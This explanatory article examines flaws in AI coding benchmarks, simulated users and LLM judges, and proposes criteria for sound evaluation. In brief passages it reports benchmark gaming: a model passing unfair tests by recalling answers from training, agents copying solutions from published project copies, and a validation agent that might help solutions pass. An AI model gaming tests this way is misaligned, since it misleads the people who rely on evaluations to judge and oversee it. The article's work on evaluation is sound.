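### Two benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws: 35.5% had tests that required code details the request didn't specify, 18.8% had tests that checked for extra functions the request didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

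One request is to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the request doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another task, the original programmer fixed three problems with a mathematical function. The request describes one of them, but the tests check all three.

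The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Skipping those tasks also made loose tests hard to find, since models usually pass them.

Tests that check requirements nobody could guess can also favor a model that saw the answer in training over one that reasons well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the request didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows it remembered the name from a later release of the software.

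OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks from Scale AI. On its 731 public tasks, leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents investigated each one by running code in the project, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

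The reviewers found tests that were too strict or too loose, misleading requests, and requests that omitted details nobody could reasonably infer. They disagreed most about loose tests. The engineers named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading request that specified one space where the hidden test required two.

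OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore means the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through loose tests, lucky guesses or memory.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It explained that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. It wants experienced developers to write new, purpose-built benchmarks. OpenAI's models also stood to gain from a switch. In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with the DeepSWE benchmark in its index, and The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus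 4.8.

Writing new tests by hand, as DeepSWE's developers did, doesn't guarantee good ones. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit that removed a single piece from known correct solutions and reran the official tests. In 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, an incomplete solution still got full marks. Some of the missing pieces may have mattered little to users, but an agent that made the same omissions would also pass.

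*Multi-step SWE* (2026) guards against unfair tests by drawing the request and the tests from the same source, such as the documented behaviour of an existing program. This works well for stated requirements but leaves little room to measure how well an agent infers unstated ones.

Gorinova and colleagues suggest declaring which behaviours of a reference solution are required and which are incidental. They also recommend tests that accept several designs, such as property-based tests. In their view, the main unsolved problem is how to specify what software should do without dictating how it does it.

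### When is it fair to test something nobody asked for?

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) is one attempt to score intent fairly. Snorkel AI developed it with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison and presented it in July. Its 100 tasks come from changes to 12 open-source projects, most of them by programmers who had already contributed at least a hundred changes. The requests read like messages to a colleague, and their median length is 31% of SWE-Bench Pro's. One describes a database backlog that grows until somebody restarts the system. It includes when the trouble usually starts but doesn't name a file or function.

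Henry Ehrenberg, who leads the project, gives three grounds on which a test can be fair:

1. The request asks for the behaviour.
2. The project has a consistent practice that affects how the software works, and an experienced engineer would expect new code to follow it. For example, a new web service should use the project's existing login system instead of inventing one.
3. General good practice requires the behaviour, and there is no defensible alternative. A service that could return 20 million items has to limit them or split them into pages, even if nobody says so.

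Anything else is usually an arbitrary choice. In one task, the agent has to add support for multi-step tasks to Harbor, a program for running AI evaluations. The original programmer's version looks for a folder called "steps". A folder called "phases" would work just as well, so a fair test can't require either name.

These three grounds would also settle the earlier examples. The bill splitter's shares must add up because there is no defensible alternative, but none of the grounds determines who pays the odd cent. Haing and colleagues' hidden rule that text without letters should come back reversed meets none of them. Their rule that unique elements should be sorted would be fair only if the surrounding project consistently returned sorted lists.

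People can still disagree about what is defensible. For instance, an internal service that never holds more than 50 items doesn't need pagination. The grounds also exclude needs that only the user knows about, so an evaluation of those needs has to let the agent ask questions, as HiL-Bench does.

### Tests written to fit the solution

A test written in advance can check Harbor's existing single-step tasks, because their format is known. It can't easily check the new feature without knowing what the agent called things. Senior SWE-Bench therefore uses a second agent, the validation agent, to write those tests after the first has finished:

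1. An expert writes a recipe that says what to check without fixing any names. For Harbor, the recipe says to run several steps and check their order and their combined score.
2. The validation agent reads the recipe and the submitted code, then writes test scripts that fit the names and formats in that code.
3. An LLM judge reviews the scripts, and the validation agent revises them if necessary.
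4. The finished scripts run on several inputs and report pass or fail, with no language model involved.

A validation agent could adapt too much to a solution and excuse the solution's faults. The judge can therefore discard a run if the tests are invalid or the agent seems to be helping the solution pass, which happens in fewer than 5% of runs. Snorkel also runs the process three times each on the reference solution and an empty one, and keeps a task only if the reference consistently passes and the empty one consistently fails.

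Three attempts can miss an unreliable process. If the validation agent wrongly failed a good solution one time in ten, the reference would still pass all three attempts 73% of the time. The reference and the empty solution are also the easiest cases to judge. Good solutions with unusual designs are harder, and Ehrenberg acknowledges that a test can wrongly require a particular name or data format. To catch such mistakes, Snorkel also tries multiple reference solutions and has experts review every task.

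Each task has a guided version with more hints. Agents have solved all but about five of the guided versions, so nearly all the tasks are possible. That doesn't prove the short requests are fair, because a hint might supply something nobody could have inferred.

Snorkel keeps half the tasks private, since models may learn or look up public answers. Blocking GitHub during a run isn't enough, because an agent can install a published copy of the project and copy the solution from it.

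### Does "taste" mean the evaluator's preferences?

Senior SWE-Bench reports two scores. The basic solve rate is the share of runs that pass all the tests, including the validation agent's tests. The tasteful solve rate also requires the code to satisfy a task-specific rubric, avoid bloat, follow the project's practices and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the last two criteria, and Snorkel averages the results.

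On 25 November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* leaderboard included these results. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of working solutions that were also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
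| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

The benchmark has only 100 tasks, so Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 2.5 points over GPT-6 Astra could easily be due to chance. All the models ran in the same agent software, which makes their scores easier to compare. Gorinova and colleagues cite another benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8%, depending on the software around it.

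Reviewers have different tastes, which could make the tasteful rate unfair. Some want every function to have a full description, while others consider that clutter. Snorkel AI says the judge looks at the surrounding code instead of applying a universal preference, so a solution isn't marked down for leaving out descriptions in a project that doesn't use them. The threshold is also low, since a solution only needs to score above 2 out of 5, which Ehrenberg compares to getting better than a D.

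The reply is convincing for habits that are visible in the project, but weaker for qualities such as "craftsmanship", which the judge assesses against one expert's solution. A sound solution could lose marks for having a different design, which is the problem the validation agent was meant to solve. A low threshold makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Snorkel says it calibrated the thresholds against human reviewers. It would also help to have other experienced programmers solve the tasks and to run the same checks on their solutions. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human changes that their projects had already merged, so some good human solutions would probably fail here too. Until someone measures how many, we can't attribute the whole 22.5-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5's two scores to poor code.

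### Rebuilding a conversation with the user

A benchmark that scores a single submission can't show how an agent responds to a user's objections. Two benchmarks from June 2026 add a simulated user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs real sessions, while *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations.

| | SWE-Together | SWE-Interact |
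|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 109, from 11,260 recorded sessions | 75, from three benchmarks |
| Source of the user's wishes | What the real user asked for | The benchmark's full instructions |
| Simulated user's behaviour | Speaks up when the agent's work calls for one of the real user's requests or objections | Starts vaguely, inspects the code and reveals requirements bit by bit |
| What decides success | An LLM judge with a fixed list of goals | The original benchmark's tests and rubrics |

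For SWE-Together, a language model writes the list of goals before the judge sees any agent's solution, so nobody can tailor the goals to a particular agent. Each goal has a weight, and a run succeeds if the goals it meets add up to at least 85% of the total. Wu and colleagues also measure how much the simulated user had to steer the agent:

user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

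A user corrects an agent by telling it that something is wrong, and nudges it by only hinting at the problem. Two corrections and three nudges give a score of 2.6. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 63% of runs and had an average score of 1.38, while MiniMax-2.7 succeeded in 40% and averaged 2.17. Two agents with the same success rate could have different scores, which would matter to the person correcting them.

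Wu and colleagues also scored the code from the original sessions as reference solutions, and only 73 of 93 passed. About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the conversation, such as explaining the cause of a problem before editing, and can't be judged from the finished code change. Agents lost marks for the same reason, so their success rates are probably too low.

In SWE-Interact, the simulated user imitates a common type of developer in the SWE-chat data, who sends short messages and nitpicks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had the full instructions and 26.7% when it had to get them from this user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the causes of 287 failed runs. Forgotten requirements and technical mistakes each made up about a third of the labels. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, so those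 failures were not the agent's fault.

A third of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and may have inherited its flawed tests. The same tests score both versions of a task, but a test that depends on an exact name does more harm when the agent has to learn the name in conversation. Commercial interests may also matter, because Scale AI, which built SWE-Interact, and Snorkel both sell data for training and evaluating models and benefit from benchmarks that show a need for more of it.

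### Do simulated users and LLM judges agree with people?

Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They chose the simulated one 46% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

A simulated user can look real without reacting as the real user would. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with two versions of an agent. The first repeated actions that the real user had objected to, and the second avoided them. If the simulated user is faithful, the second version should finish more of the work with fewer messages. It won only 55.6% of comparisons with SWE-Together's simulated user and 50.6% with SWE-Interact's, counting ties as half a win. Neither result was clearly better than chance.

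The two simulated users failed in different ways. SWE-Together's let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in, at least once in 96.1% of replays. SWE-Interact's asked for work that the real user had never requested in 70.2% of replays. Kim and colleagues' own simulated user did better, with the careful agent winning 66.3% of comparisons, but it too asked for extra work in about half of the replays. Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the simulated user that did best on it, and SWE-Interact's user was not meant to imitate a particular person. Still, the test reveals a weakness that the guessing game missed.

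Kim and colleagues also had 16 people review simulated versions of themselves. The participants marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Some found their simulated version too formal or too insistent.

An agent's score can also depend on which model simulates the user. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of SWE-Interact's tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found differences of up to 9 percentage points in customer service tasks. Compared with real people, simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

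More capable models aren't consistently better at simulating users, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which scores simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely they resemble real ones. The best scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The study also found that automatic pass or fail results poorly predicted how people rated the service.

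The evidence on LLM judges is mixed as well. In OpenAI's second audit, the engineers agreed with the agents' labels in 74% of cases. In *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, Faros AI, which sells code scoring, examined 152 solutions that had failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests but that its judge had rated above the average passing solution. About 23% were valid solutions with a different design, which the tests had wrongly rejected. In about a fifth, the judge had missed a real defect, such as a placeholder presented as finished code. Most of the others were nearly right, but a pass-or-fail test gives no partial credit. A language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that a person should look when a judge and a test disagree.

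### Whose intent counts?

A program can affect more people than the one who requested it. A shop owner may want a payment retry by this afternoon, the shop's customers want to be charged only once, and the programmer who maintains the code wants to understand it next year. The same program often suits them all, but someone who needs a prototype for a single meeting may not care about the quality checks in Senior SWE-Bench, while a maintainer might reject code that fails them.

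Each evaluation represents different people's intent. METR asked maintainers, SWE-Together follows the developer in the recorded session, and PersonaCodeBench simulates people in several roles. A combined score would hide these differences. On Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5 has a slightly higher basic solve rate than GPT-6 Astra but a slightly lower tasteful solve rate, so a user building a throwaway prototype and a maintainer might prefer different models.

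Users also differ in how they work. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 sessions with five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks with detailed opening requests and third on those with brief ones. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third on the detailed requests and first on the brief ones. These groups contain only 26 and 32 tasks, but an evaluation that always uses the same style of request could easily recommend the wrong model to some users.

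These evaluations largely leave out customers. Gorinova and colleagues regard evidence from after release, such as customer feedback and incident reports, as the closest to the truth. But it takes days or weeks to arrive and is hard to trace to one change. They suggest using it to find out which faster checks to trust.

When interests conflict, an evaluator could let the user decide matters of convenience, such as screen layout, but count serious harm to others as a failure regardless of the request. Charging a customer twice would then be a failure even if the shop owner didn't mind. Whatever the approach, the evaluator should say whose judgement the score represents.

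### What a sound evaluation needs

- A reason for every hidden requirement, so that an agent doesn't fail for not guessing the name "get_annotation".
- Trial runs with several good solutions, to expose strict tests, and with deliberately damaged ones, to expose loose tests like those in DeepSWE.
- Attempts by people who get the same short request as the agent, which Haing and colleagues' experiment lacked.
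- Credit for asking, or for stating a reasonable assumption, when nothing in the project settles a question. HiL-Bench gives no credit for an assumption.
- Private tasks and a check for copied answers, because GPT-5.2 passed unfair tests by remembering the software's later releases.
- Simulated users that object when real users did, and results from more than one of them, because changing the model that played the user moved Claude Opus 4.8's score by 8 points.
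- LLM judges that experts have checked on the same kind of work, with goals that the submitted material can actually meet. SWE-Together's judge failed a fifth of the reference solutions, partly because code can't show an explanation given in conversation.
- Separate scores for working code, code quality and the user's effort, because a single number can't serve both a maintainer and someone who needs a prototype by this afternoon.
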